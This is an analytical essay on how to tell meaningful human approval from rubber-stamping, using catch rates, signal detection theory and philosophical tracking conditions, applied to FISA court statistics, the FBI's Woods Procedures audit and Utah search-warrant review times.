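# Testing whether human approval is meaningful or a rubber stamp

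## What does it mean for an approval to depend on what is approved?

Many institutions let an action go ahead only after a person has reviewed and approved it. Police officers take an application for a search warrant to a judge, and journal editors send a manuscript to referees. To wiretap suspected foreign agents, American intelligence agencies apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which critics often call a rubber stamp. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) have recently begun to ask their users for permission before they run a command. A *proposal* is whatever is submitted for approval, and the *reviewer* is the person or body that approves or rejects it.

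Human approval exists to keep bad proposals from taking effect. It does so only if the reviewer would have rejected a bad one. An approval alone is poor evidence of that, because a judge's signature looks the same whether the judge read all forty pages of an application or none of them.

The question to ask about an approval is counterfactual: would the reviewer have rejected this proposal if it had been bad? *Rubber-stamping* means approving in a way that does not depend on whether the proposal is good or bad. A quick approval or a long run of approvals may be a symptom of rubber-stamping, but neither is enough to establish it. A reviewer can also rubber-stamp slowly, or while rejecting some proposals at random.

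### The rates behind an approval rate

Nobody can rerun a single decision with a worse proposal in place of the real one, so any measurement has to work over many proposals. It needs these quantities:

- The *base rate*, b, is the share of all proposals that are bad.
- The *catch rate*, c, is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects.
- The *false-rejection rate*, f, is the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects.
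- *Counterfactual sensitivity* is c − f, or how far a proposal's being bad raises the chance of rejection.

Counterfactual sensitivity is the rate at which a reviewer rejects bad proposals minus the rate at which they reject good ones. It is 1 for a reviewer who rejects every bad proposal and no good one, 0 for a rubber stamp, and negative for a reviewer who rejects good proposals more often than bad ones. Medicine has long scored diagnostic tests by the same difference, called Youden's index. A test that scores 0 comes out positive as often in healthy people as in sick ones.

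The approval rate follows from the first three quantities. A share 1 − b of the proposals is good, and the reviewer approves 1 − f of those. A share b is bad, and the reviewer approves 1 − c of those. Hence:

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c)

Here are three invented reviewers who all approve 97% of what they get.

| Reviewer | Base rate | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Approval rate | Bad proposals approved, per 100 submitted | Counterfactual sensitivity |
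|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 | 1 |
| Random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 97% | about 3 | 0 |
| Lenient | 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% | 7 | 0.3 |

Of the 97 proposals the random reviewer approves, about 2.9 are bad. That is 3%, the same share as in the pile before he reviewed it, so his approval carries no information about whether a proposal is bad. The lenient reviewer lets through more bad proposals than he does, despite her better score, because her pile has more of them. If the random reviewer were given her pile, he would approve 9.7 of its 10 bad proposals on average.

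The rejection rate equals f + b(c − f). Official statistics usually give only the rejection rate and leave f, b and c unknown, so an approval rate of 97% is compatible with any counterfactual sensitivity from 0 to 1. If the base rate is known from another source, the rejection rate does limit how many of the bad proposals the reviewer could have stopped. A reviewer who rejects 3 proposals in 100 cannot have stopped more than 3 bad ones, so if 10 were bad, at least 7 were approved. The lenient reviewer stops 3 bad proposals, the most possible with three refusals.

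### Skill at telling, and readiness to say no

A reviewer can approve bad proposals because she cannot tell them from good ones, or because she can tell them apart quite well but refuses only when she is nearly certain a proposal is bad. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

*Beyond detection rate* describes a model that puts all the evidence for a decision on a single scale. Applied to review, the scale runs from "looks fine" to "looks bad". Bad proposals sit higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so some good proposals look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The reviewer picks a point on the scale, the *criterion*, and rejects whatever lies above it. The reviewer's skill, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The position of the criterion reflects how ready the reviewer is to say no. *Sensitivity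 to visual features in inattentional blindness* points out that observers can move the criterion to suit the payoffs. If a refusal requires an afternoon of written justification and an approval requires nothing, the reviewer will probably move the criterion up and reject fewer proposals.

If the two groups follow normal curves of equal spread, then d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a linguistics paper, gives a toy example in which people judge whether sentences are acceptable, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The z-values are 0.842 and −0.253, so d′ is 1.095. A reviewer who rejects 80% of bad proposals and 40% of good ones has the same d′, as does one who rejects 29% of the bad and 5% of the good, or one who rejects 2.3% of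 the bad and 0.1% of the good. These three reviewers are equally skilled, but their counterfactual sensitivities are 0.40, 0.24 and about 0.02, so the last reviewer's approval is of almost no use to anyone relying on it.

(The psychologists' own word for d′ is "sensitivity". Counterfactual sensitivity is a different number, since it depends on the criterion as well as on d′.)

The lenient reviewer in the table has a false-rejection rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formula breaks down. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a perception study, handled such cases by adding a count of 0.5 to the relevant cell. With that correction, her d′ for 100 proposals, 90 of them good, is about 2.0, which is respectable. If she moved her criterion to the midpoint between the two groups, she would catch about 84% of the bad proposals (8 of 10, up from 3) and wrongly reject about 16% of the good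 ones (14 of 90, up from none). These figures depend on the equal-spread assumption and a tiny sample, but they suggest that more training is the wrong remedy for her. If catching more bad proposals is worth rejecting more good ones, she needs a reason to reject more often.

A high approval rate can be the right policy for a reviewer who has modest skill and sees mostly good proposals. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI system and distinguishes their ability to tell whether the advice is correct from their general tendency to accept it. When the person and the system are about equally accurate, a neutral tendency works best. Leaning towards acceptance improves the result when the system is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is more accurate.

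Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee such systems, treating inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signals to detect. Measures of accuracy or of agreement with the AI do not show how much evidence a person demands before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) opens with two imaginary forensic analysts who use AI tools to find suspects in thousands of files. Both trust their tools and reach identical outcomes, but the tools encourage different decision strategies.

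### Bad by what standard, and visible to whom

These rates are meaningful only if we define which proposals are bad. A *bad proposal* has to be one that the reviewer ought to reject by a standard set independently of the reviewer's verdict. If "bad" meant "whatever the reviewer rejects", every reviewer would have a catch rate of 100%.

This dependence is hard to test. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting* (2026) compares AI-written reviews of 20 computer architecture submissions with human reviews of the same papers, and treats the human reviews as the correct answer. The paper concedes that human review is subjective and varies between reviewers. This design may be good enough for testing whether software reproduces what referees write, but it could never reveal a flaw that the referees missed, because anything they missed is not counted as a flaw.

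The standard can come from later events, from a fuller investigation, or from a tester who planted the error and so knows it is there. Later events can show that an approval was wrong, but they rarely show that a rejection was wrong, because rejected proposals usually do not go ahead.

Regulators have also started to define oversight by its results. EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm. This standard doesn't rely on the reviewer's own verdict, but impact depends on the base rate of bad proposals as well as on the reviewer. A reviewer who receives only good proposals has no measurable effect on outcomes, even if she would have stopped a bad one. Counterfactual sensitivity describes how she would respond to a bad proposal, so it can be high even in a year when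 none arrives.

A reviewer's catch rate also depends as much on what she is in a position to see as on her diligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes successful monitoring depend first on whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely for the person doing it, and then on whether that person can notice them. Suppose that 10 warrant applications are bad, 4 because of a contradiction on the page and 6 because the officer left out a fact that the judge had no way of learning. A flawless reader would catch 4, which is 100% of the flaws she could see and 40% overall. The 100% is the fair figure for judging her, but the 40% is what matters to the people whose homes the police want to search. She could not raise it by trying harder, so somebody would have to change the information she receives.

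### Older versions of the idea

Philosophers studied this kind of dependence long before anyone applied it to approval procedures. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge is belief that tracks the truth. Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020) divides his analysis into four conditions: a person knows that p if p is true, she believes p, she would not believe p if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. The third is called the *sensitivity condition*. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, find versions of it in earlier work by Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976).

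A tennis example in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) shows what the condition excludes. You are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and leave the room to get a coffee. While you are out, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving a match point, conclude that he is champion and switch off. The real match later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing had he lost. Someone who approves a sound application without reading it is in much the same position, because they would have approved it even if it were unsound.

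Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, rewrote Nozick's conditions as probabilities. Tracking p requires a high probability of not believing p given that p is false, and a high probability of believing p given that p is true. If p is "this proposal is good" and approving stands in for believing, the first probability is the catch rate and the second is 1 minus the false-rejection rate. Roush holds that how high they must be depends on how bad each kind of error is for whoever is doing the evaluating, which seems the right way to set a pass mark for a reviewer too. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, gives thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory, but much of that dispute is about what knowledge is, which someone relying on a reviewer to stop bad proposals doesn't need to settle.

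A second strand comes from work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, hold that people have the control that responsibility requires when their actions issue from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the two parts of responsiveness with the example of buying a $50 concert ticket. You are *receptive* to reasons if you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy, and *reactive* if you could also act on that reason. Receptivity has to follow a pattern that makes sense, so a buyer who would see $5 million but not $6 million as a reason not to buy does not meet the condition. A reviewer who overlooks a flaw has a problem with receptivity, while one who sees the flaw but signs because the boss is waiting has a problem with reactivity.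 This distinction roughly matches the one between skill and readiness to say no.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combined the two strands in a theory of *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They argue that having a human present is not enough, since the human may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. Their *tracking* condition requires the whole decision-making system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. A separate *tracing* condition requires that some human understand the system and its effects, and that others may hold that person accountable for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs.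 Similarly, a referee who rejects badly formatted papers will have a high catch rate as long as the bad papers are also the badly formatted ones.

### Which bad proposal?

Each of these accounts depends on what would happen if things were different, and a proposal can be bad in many ways. An AI agent might propose wiping a customer database, or it might propose a sensible plan with one wrong folder name in step nine. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of blatant cases like the first and 10% of subtle cases like the second. Her overall catch rate is 78% if four in five bad proposals are blatant and 27% if four in five are subtle, even though the reviewer is the same.

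On the usual reading, Nozick's condition concerns the possible situation most similar to the actual one. For a sound warrant application, that is presumably the same application with one false date, which makes for a very hard test. Roush thinks similarity is the wrong guide, and that what matters is how you would do in the situations you have a fair chance of meeting. Suppose you look at a tree and know that it is there. A world where a freak cosmic ray has vaporised the tree and sits in its place, looking just like it, is physically far closer to ours than a world where landscapers have cut the tree down and removed it. Yet the cosmic ray does not threaten your knowledge, because it is too improbable to matter. By Roush's rule, the relevant bad proposals are the likely ones, each weighted by how often it turns up. A catch rate measured on the real stream of proposals already includes that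 weighting.

This seems the better answer, though it leaves two problems. One is that an average can hide a blind spot. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man called Tony who sees that causing pain is a reason not to slap people, except when the person is you. He responds to reasons in general, but not to the one that matters when he slaps you. They consider stipulating that anyone who can recognise one reason of a type can recognise all reasons of that type, but the problem returns if Tony is blind to a whole type. Their last revision requires that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. For a reviewer, that means measuring a catch rate for each kind of flaw, because she could have a good overall rate and still always miss the kind of flaw in the proposal before her.

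The other problem is that the weights can change. Honest mistakes are somewhat regular, so last year's mix of blatant and subtle flaws is a fair guide to this year's. But a proposer who wants a bad proposal approved, and who has learned which flaws the reviewer overlooks, will send proposals with those flaws. This shifts the weight toward proposals she misses, so a catch rate measured on last year's honest mistakes will be too high.

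## Does the FISA court's approval rate show that it is a rubber stamp?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, usually called the FISA court, decides whether American agencies may secretly tap a person's communications or search their property to gather foreign intelligence. Congress created it through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Eleven federal district judges serve on it for up to seven years each and take turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time. To grant an ordinary application, the duty judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the phone, account or premises that the agency wants to watch. Permission to watch an American lasts up to 90 days, and then the agency has to apply again.

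The judge normally hears only from the government, and the target doesn't know about the application. A suspect in a criminal case may be able to contest a wiretap later, but FISA orders have generally not faced such challenges, according to the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The court can appoint outside lawyers to advise it, and must consider doing so when an application raises a novel legal question. The court and its appeal court made seven such appointments in 2024, when there were 352 applications, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

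### Eleven refusals in 33,900

The "99.9 percent" approval rate that critics quote comes from totals for the court's first decades. Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, a 2014 law-review essay, reports that judges denied 11 of 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%. The *Fact Sheet* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives nearly the same totals (11 rejections and 33,942 approvals) and adds that the court modified 504 applications, or about 1.5%.

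A rejection rate that low limits how many bad applications the court can have stopped. If only one application in 1,000 was bad, there were about 34 bad ones, and 11 refusals could have stopped at most a third of them. The figure is damning unless the court stopped bad applications before anyone counted them, as the judges have argued, or hardly any bad applications reached it, as Clarke argues.

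### Refusals that happen before the count

In July 2013, the court's presiding judge described its procedure in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Walton 2013). The rules require the government to submit a proposed application, nearly final but without senior officials' signatures, at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff attorney at the court checks it against the statute, often phones the Justice Department's lawyers with questions, and writes the judge an analysis that lists any weaknesses. The judge reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which might be to approve, approve with conditions, ask for more facts or hold a hearing. The government files a final application, often with changes, only after the staff attorney has told it the judge's view. If it learns that the judge plans to refuse, it may not file one.

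The press took its 99% approval rate from the Attorney General's yearly statistics, which counted only final applications and so excluded refusals at the proposal stage.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) now reports counts of both final and proposed applications each year. In 2025 it filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. Of these, 250 requested electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250, eight of them with modifications. The Administrative Office counted 257 proposed applications. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. The difference between 257 and 254 equals the number of full denials, so the government probably dropped those three applications after hearing the judge's preliminary view.

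The approval rate for 2025 thus depends on what one counts as a refusal:

| What counts as a refusal | Applications counted | Refusals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of a final application for electronic surveillance | 250 | 0 | 100% |
| Denial in full of a proposed application | 257 | 3 | 98.8% |
| Denial in full or in part of a proposed application | 257 | 18 | 93.0% |
| Anything other than granting the order as proposed | 257 | 100 | 61.1% |

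The two counts differ even more in the report's section on business records. The government made only three applications for these records in 2025. The court modified none of them if we count final applications, and all three if we count proposed applications.

Proposed applications are the better basis for judging the reviewer, because the judge has already reacted to them. The modifications are harder to interpret. The Administrative Office's definition includes shortening the surveillance period, adding a reporting requirement, changing the description of a target, and rewriting the rules that limit what agencies may keep about Americans. Some of these changes probably fix a bad application and others add a routine condition to a good one, but the statistics count them together. The statistics also omit cases in which the judge's questions led the government to add facts supporting probable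 cause, arguably the most important change a sceptical judge can bring about, because those facts changed the application and not the order.

Walton (2013) sent Congress a figure in October that did include such cases. From July to September of that year, 24.4% of matters "ultimately involved substantive changes" to the government's information or to the powers granted, as a result of the court's inquiry or action. The official count for all of 2013, which Lawfare cites, lists 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, of which none were denied and 34, or about 2%, were modified. Walton cautioned that the court was trying to measure the results of informal conversations, and that it took judgement to decide when a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

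James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021 and ended his term as its presiding judge, gave a similar defence at a privacy conference in March 2026. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports him saying that the court requires changes to about 20% of applications before approving them. He also gave examples of what judges ask, such as how the agency knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer.

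These figures refute the charge that the judges sign whatever arrives, but they don't establish that the judges can tell good applications from bad. A judge who sent back a quarter of applications at random would roughly match Walton's 24.4% and have a counterfactual sensitivity of zero. Boasberg's examples are reassuring because they are questions that would separate weak applications from strong ones, but a handful of examples from a judge defending his own court is little evidence.

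A higher court has found the FISA court's judges too strict at least once. In 2002 the judges approved two applications "as modified". The government treated the modifications as partial denials and appealed, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review told the judges to grant the applications as submitted, according to the notes in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, a table kept by the privacy group EPIC. By the appeal court's reading of the law, the modifications were false rejections.

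### Clarke's explanation

Conor Clarke argues that both the critics and the judges give the approval rate too much attention, because the applications are not a representative sample of all the surveillance that agencies would like to do. An application takes scarce experts' time to prepare, and a government lawyer who makes a losing argument has to face the same few judges again. The parties to an ordinary lawsuit will settle if they can both foresee the result, but in a one-sided proceeding there is nobody to settle with, so an agency that expects to lose doesn't apply.

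This explanation works only if the agency can predict what the judge will do. Clarke gives two reasons to think it can. Agencies have learned what the court accepts from filing 33,900 requests, and in uncertain cases they learn the judge's preliminary view before the final filing. He suggests that these preliminary views explain why the approval rate is nearly perfect rather than just high. Without them, agencies would sometimes file requests with, say, an 80% chance of approval, and the court would reject some. Instead, agencies can improve a request until it passes or drop it.

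If Clarke is right, other one-sided proceedings should also have high approval rates, and they do. Judges approved 99.93% of the 50,419 requests that federal and state agencies made for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. Walton had made the same comparison in his July letter, citing 5 refusals among 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012. In the year to September 2008, federal judges approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the target. Rates are lower where the applicants are not government agencies that apply all the time. Connecticut courts approved 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases, and the American patent office approved 92% of requests to re-examine a patent. That fits Clarke's account, since somebody seeking a restraining order for the first time has little idea what the judge will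 accept, though these proceedings differ from surveillance cases in many other ways.

James Carr, a former judge of the court, attributed the high approval rate to the low standard of proof that FISA sets. Clarke replies that the approval rate should then be lower where the standard is higher. It is not lower for delayed-notice warrants, for which agencies must justify both the search and the delay.

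One objection is that judges may rubber-stamp wiretaps too. Clarke calls this credible, but says it is a complaint about one-sided proceedings in general, not the FISA court in particular. That seems fair to the court, but it doesn't show whether the court's approvals are meaningful.

Clarke's argument shows that a strict court could have an approval rate near 100%, because agencies would hold back their weak applications. But a court that approved everything would have the same rate, so the rate alone can't show which kind of court this is. The difference would be in the quality of the applications, since agencies facing a lax court would have no reason to hold back weak ones. Clarke concludes that people should look at what the court approves rather than how often. He also predicted that reform would not change the rate. Counting final applications, it was still 100% in 2025, but both kinds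 of court would have produced that result.

### When the refusals went up

The FISA court denied 4.7% of applications in full or in part in 2017, up from 2.0% in 2016. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported 1,614 applications for 2017, of which the court denied 26 in full and 50 in part and modified 391. iNFOnews' *US surveillance court denied few monitoring requests in 2016* (2017) lists 1,752 applications for 2016, of which the court denied 9 in full and 26 in part and modified 339.

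The Washington Times (2018) made the change look much bigger by comparing the 26 full denials of 2017 with a total of only 21 rejections in the four decades before Donald Trump took office. Part of that increase comes from a change in what was counted. The figures for most of the earlier period cover only final applications, while the 26 include applications that the government withdrew or never finalised after hearing that the court would not grant them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018) also warned that the raw numbers offer little insight on their own.

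Even the like-for-like rise from 2.0% to 4.7% has several possible causes. The rejection rate is f + b(c − f), so it goes up if agencies submit more bad applications, if judges get better at spotting them, or if judges become more willing to refuse good and bad ones alike. The published figures don't show which of these happened. In 2024 the court ruled on 307 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches and denied none in full, and in 2025 it denied 3 of 257. Here too, nobody outside the court can tell whether the judges were more lenient in 2024 or the applications were better.

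One refusal is much more informative than the yearly totals. It concerned a certification under Section 702 of the Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. Instead, the court reviews the categories of intelligence that agencies want to collect and their rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the data. In 2024 Congress widened the legal definition of foreign intelligence to cover drug trafficking, and the government submitted a certification to collect it. In February 2025 the court found the certification lawful in most respects, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025). But it held that the National Security Agency's and the CIA's rules for handling information about Americans violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches,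 unless the agencies added a stricter test of necessity. The government rewrote the rules and resubmitted them, and the court approved the new version on 9 April 2025 (ODNI, *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026).

This is close to the experiment one would want to run on any reviewer. The same court received nearly the same proposal twice, rejecting it when it had a particular flaw and approving it once the flaw was gone. A tally of final outcomes would record one approval. But this is a single case, and in one respect an easy one, because the flaw lay in the wording of rules the judges had in front of them and raised a question of law that judges are trained to answer. Disputes over Section 702 have continued. Nextgov's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the Justice Department would appeal a ruling from the court's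 yearly review. An anonymous source linked the ruling to the tools that agencies use to filter the raw data.

### What the court approved that was wrong

The worst errors known to have passed through the court were factual. The court approved four applications, an original and three renewals, for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Inspector General reported significant errors or omissions in all four. He concluded that the FBI had not given the court complete and accurate information, which impaired the court's ability to meaningfully assess probable cause.

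The FBI's internal checks, known as the Woods Procedures, should have caught these errors. The case agent compiles a file with a document to support every factual claim in the application. A supervisor reviews the file and signs a form confirming that the claims are supported. The judge then works from the application and relies on the government's declaration that the facts are sound.

To find out whether the Page applications were unusual, the Inspector General audited a wider sample. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) gives the first results. The auditors picked 29 applications from more than 700 that eight FBI field offices had submitted over five years. All 29 concerned Americans and had been approved. The FBI could not produce the original file for four of them. In each of the other 25, the auditors found claims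 that the file contradicted or did not clearly support. They found about 20 such claims per application on average, and about 65 in the worst.

The Justice Department and the FBI then checked the 29 applications against everything in the FBI's records and told the court they had found 209 errors in 27 of them. They judged four of the errors, in three applications, to be material, meaning relevant to the finding of probable cause. They said none of the 209 had undermined any of the court's findings.

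The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes the four material errors:

- An application said that the target had expressed support for an organisation, and left out evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.
- An application described support for a specific group where the file showed support for a cause.
- An application said that the target was using a financial account as of a certain date, although some of the evidence was several years older.
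- An application cited two informants and left out the required statement on the reliability of one of them.

The Justice Department assessed the errors in its own applications, and some of its assessments look lenient. One application said that the target had returned from the country whose spying worried the FBI, but according to the file, the trip was to a different continent. The department called this error immaterial. The Inspector General did not judge which errors were material, and declined to guess whether any would have changed the court's decision. So the audit has a standard independent of the court, but the department that wrote the applications also applied the standard.

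Even if one accepts the grades and counts an application with a material error as a bad proposal, the audit can't show what share of bad applications the court catches. The auditors looked only at applications that the court had approved, so the sample included three bad applications that it had missed but could not include any that it had stopped. If 3 in 29 were typical of approved applications, and if every application that the court denied in full in 2016 (0.5% of the total) had contained a material error, the court would have stopped about 1 in 20 of the applications with such errors. That is a rough upper limit, and a shaky one, because the auditors didn't choose their sample at random and the court may have had other errors corrected without denying anything.

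Even so, the true share is probably low, for reasons that have little to do with the judges' diligence. Only one of the four material errors, the missing statement about an informant, could have been visible to somebody reading the application. A judge would have needed the FBI's file to find the other three. One visible flaw in 29 applications is too little to show how often judges catch the flaws they can see, but their catch rate on all flaws cannot be high as long as they depend on the applicant for the facts.

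This also weakens Clarke's argument in the cases that matter most. Agencies hold back applications that they expect the judge to refuse. But an agent who leaves out an awkward fact, carelessly or on purpose, has no reason to expect a refusal, because the judge will never learn of it. Selection can keep legally weak applications away from the court, but not applications that look strong but have false or missing facts.

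The charge of rubber-stamping fits the FBI's supervisors better. They had the file, and the rules required them to certify that it supported every claim. Yet the auditors found unsupported claims in all 25 files, and little evidence that supervisors had reviewed the files thoroughly. Lawyers from the FBI and the Justice Department had already examined 42 applications from the same eight offices and recorded about 390 problems. According to Horowitz, their reports classed none of these as material. But the FBI had never asked the Justice Department office responsible for judging materiality to look at the roughly 250 problems that FBI lawyers had found.

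When the judges have learned of errors, they have acted. In November 2000, the court complained about errors in 75 applications from counterterrorism cases, and the FBI responded by adopting the Woods Procedures. About 20 years later, the auditors found that the FBI had not properly followed those procedures in any of the 29 applications. On 3 April 2020, four days after Horowitz's memorandum, the court ordered the department to report which of the misstatements in the 29 applications were material and whether they invalidated the court's orders.

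## Can a careful reviewer approve almost everything?

A careful reviewer can approve almost everything if the people who write the proposals know what she would refuse. Clarke used this argument to explain the FISA court's approval rate, and it applies to any reviewer who deals with the same proposers repeatedly. Once they learn her standard, they can withhold a weak proposal, fix it before submitting it, or withdraw it when she starts asking questions.

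Suppose the police in one town are considering 100 searches and have too little evidence for 20 of them. They know that their judge reads carefully, so they hold back 19 of the 20. She receives 81 applications and refuses the one with too little evidence, for an approval rate of 98.8%. The police in the next town are considering the same mix of searches, but their judge signs everything, so they submit all 100 and his approval rate is 100%. The two rates are about one percentage point apart, but the first judge approved no searches without enough evidence and the second approved 20.

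The careful judge has most of her effect before the police file an application. Let w be the share of bad proposals that proposers hold back or repair, and c the share of the remaining bad proposals that the reviewer catches. The total share stopped is then 1 − (1 − w)(1 − c). In the first town, w is 95% and c is 100%, so every bad proposal is stopped. If the judge stopped reading tomorrow, c would fall to 0, but the total would fall only to 95% and stay there for as long as the police believed she was reading. Her approval rate would rise from 98.8% to 100%, which nobody would notice. The protection would wear off as officers found out that weak applications were getting through.

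Selection also changes the kind of bad proposal that reaches the reviewer. Officers hold back applications whose flaws they can see and expect the judge to see. The remaining flaws are ones the officers missed or hope the judge will miss. A hypothetical reviewer might catch 95% of blatant flaws and 10% of subtle ones. If proposers stop sending her the blatant cases because she is strict, her catch rate drops to 10%, even though she reviews exactly as before.

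Legal scholars have studied this problem in lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that cases with a predictable verdict tend to settle, so the cases that reach trial are mostly close calls rather than a random sample. They predicted that under certain conditions plaintiffs would win about half of these trials. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, conclude that the selection idea has held up well, but that the evidence and most models of litigation don't support the 50% prediction.

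Selection works differently for warrants, because a police officer submits his strong applications as well as the close ones. That pushes the approval rate towards 100% rather than 50%. He will submit fewer weak applications if a refusal would lose him a day's work or the judge's good opinion than if it would have no consequences for him.

### What a rejection rate can still establish

A reviewer can't have stopped more bad proposals than she refused in total. The bad proposals she catches are a share bc of everything submitted, so bc is at most the rejection rate, r, and therefore:

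c ≤ r / b

The catch rate, meaning the share of bad proposals that a reviewer rejects, cannot exceed the rejection rate divided by the share of proposals that are bad. If a body rejects 3% of proposals and at least 10% are bad, it catches at most 30% of the bad ones. When exactly 10% are bad, it reaches 30% only if it never rejects a good proposal. If it wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, those account for 0.9 of its 3 rejections per 100 proposals, and the catch rate falls to 21%.

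This bound can show that a reviewer is failing but not that she is succeeding, because all of her refusals might have been mistakes. If the base rate of bad proposals is no higher than the rejection rate, the bound is 100% or more and rules nothing out. Selection can cause this, because a strict reviewer and well-informed proposers can push the base rate close to zero. To learn more, we need evidence about the proposals themselves.

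### Judges who see similar applications

If two reviewers get similar proposals and one refuses far more often, the quality of the proposals can't fully explain the difference. The best data of this kind come from Utah. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025) examines 33,465 search warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges through an electronic system between March 2017 and January 2020. The officer fills in a template and swears to the facts in an affidavit. The system then alerts the judge on call and records to the second when she first opens the application and when she decides.

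Judges approved 89.9% of applications at first submission and denied 6.2%, while officers withdrew the other 3.9%. Excluding the withdrawals gives the article's headline figure of 93%. Judges approved another 7.1% after officers resubmitted them, bringing the total to 97% of all applications, or 98% without the withdrawals.

Resubmissions make the bound hard to apply. Judges stopped about 10% of applications at least once, but officers could resubmit them, and only 3% never got through. One application was submitted 17 times. Suppose 20% of applications were bad to begin with. If officers fixed every rejected application before resubmitting it, judges caught at most about 50% of the bad ones. If officers changed nothing and just asked again or waited for another judge, judges caught at most 15%. Nobody can check which is closer to the truth, because Utah's courts keep the text of approved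 applications only.

Some withdrawals may also be refusals in effect. The system recorded a median of about six and a half minutes between a judge first opening an application and its withdrawal. That would be long enough for a judge to raise a problem, although judges told the researchers they seldom talk to officers before deciding.

The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and more than 3,600 reviews took a minute or less. Reviews were also fast before electronic warrants, with a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds in an observational study of 84 warrant proceedings published in 1985. Utah judges took longer to deny an application (a median of 6:54) than to approve one (2:50). De Figueiredo and colleagues note that denials should in theory be quicker, because a judge can stop at the first missing element but has to check them all before approving. They conclude that judges expect to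 approve and do so quickly if everything looks normal. Paperwork may explain part of the gap, because the system prompts judges for a reason when they deny an application and fills in most of an approved warrant automatically. The gap still suggests that judges slow down when something looks wrong, which a reviewer who never read the applications would not do.

The correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge took to approve it was only 0.07. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests a perfunctory reading. The study's own regression is more favorable to the judges. After controlling for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, each additional 600 words added about a minute, a statistically significant effect. But 600 words a minute is about the speed at which people scan a text for particular words,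 and adults normally read non-fiction at about 240. A judge who has seen hundreds of near-identical drink-driving applications may only need to scan the next one. Such routine applications probably explain part of the speed, since the median approval took 1 minute 59 seconds for motor-vehicle cases and 3 minutes 35 seconds for violent crime.

Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. It says it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and the researchers chose not to correct them, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary puts the average review at about 12 minutes, which is consistent with a median of three minutes because a few very long reviews raise an average a lot. The researchers' average is 9 minutes without the 17 reviews that lasted more than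 60 hours, and nearly 23 minutes with them.

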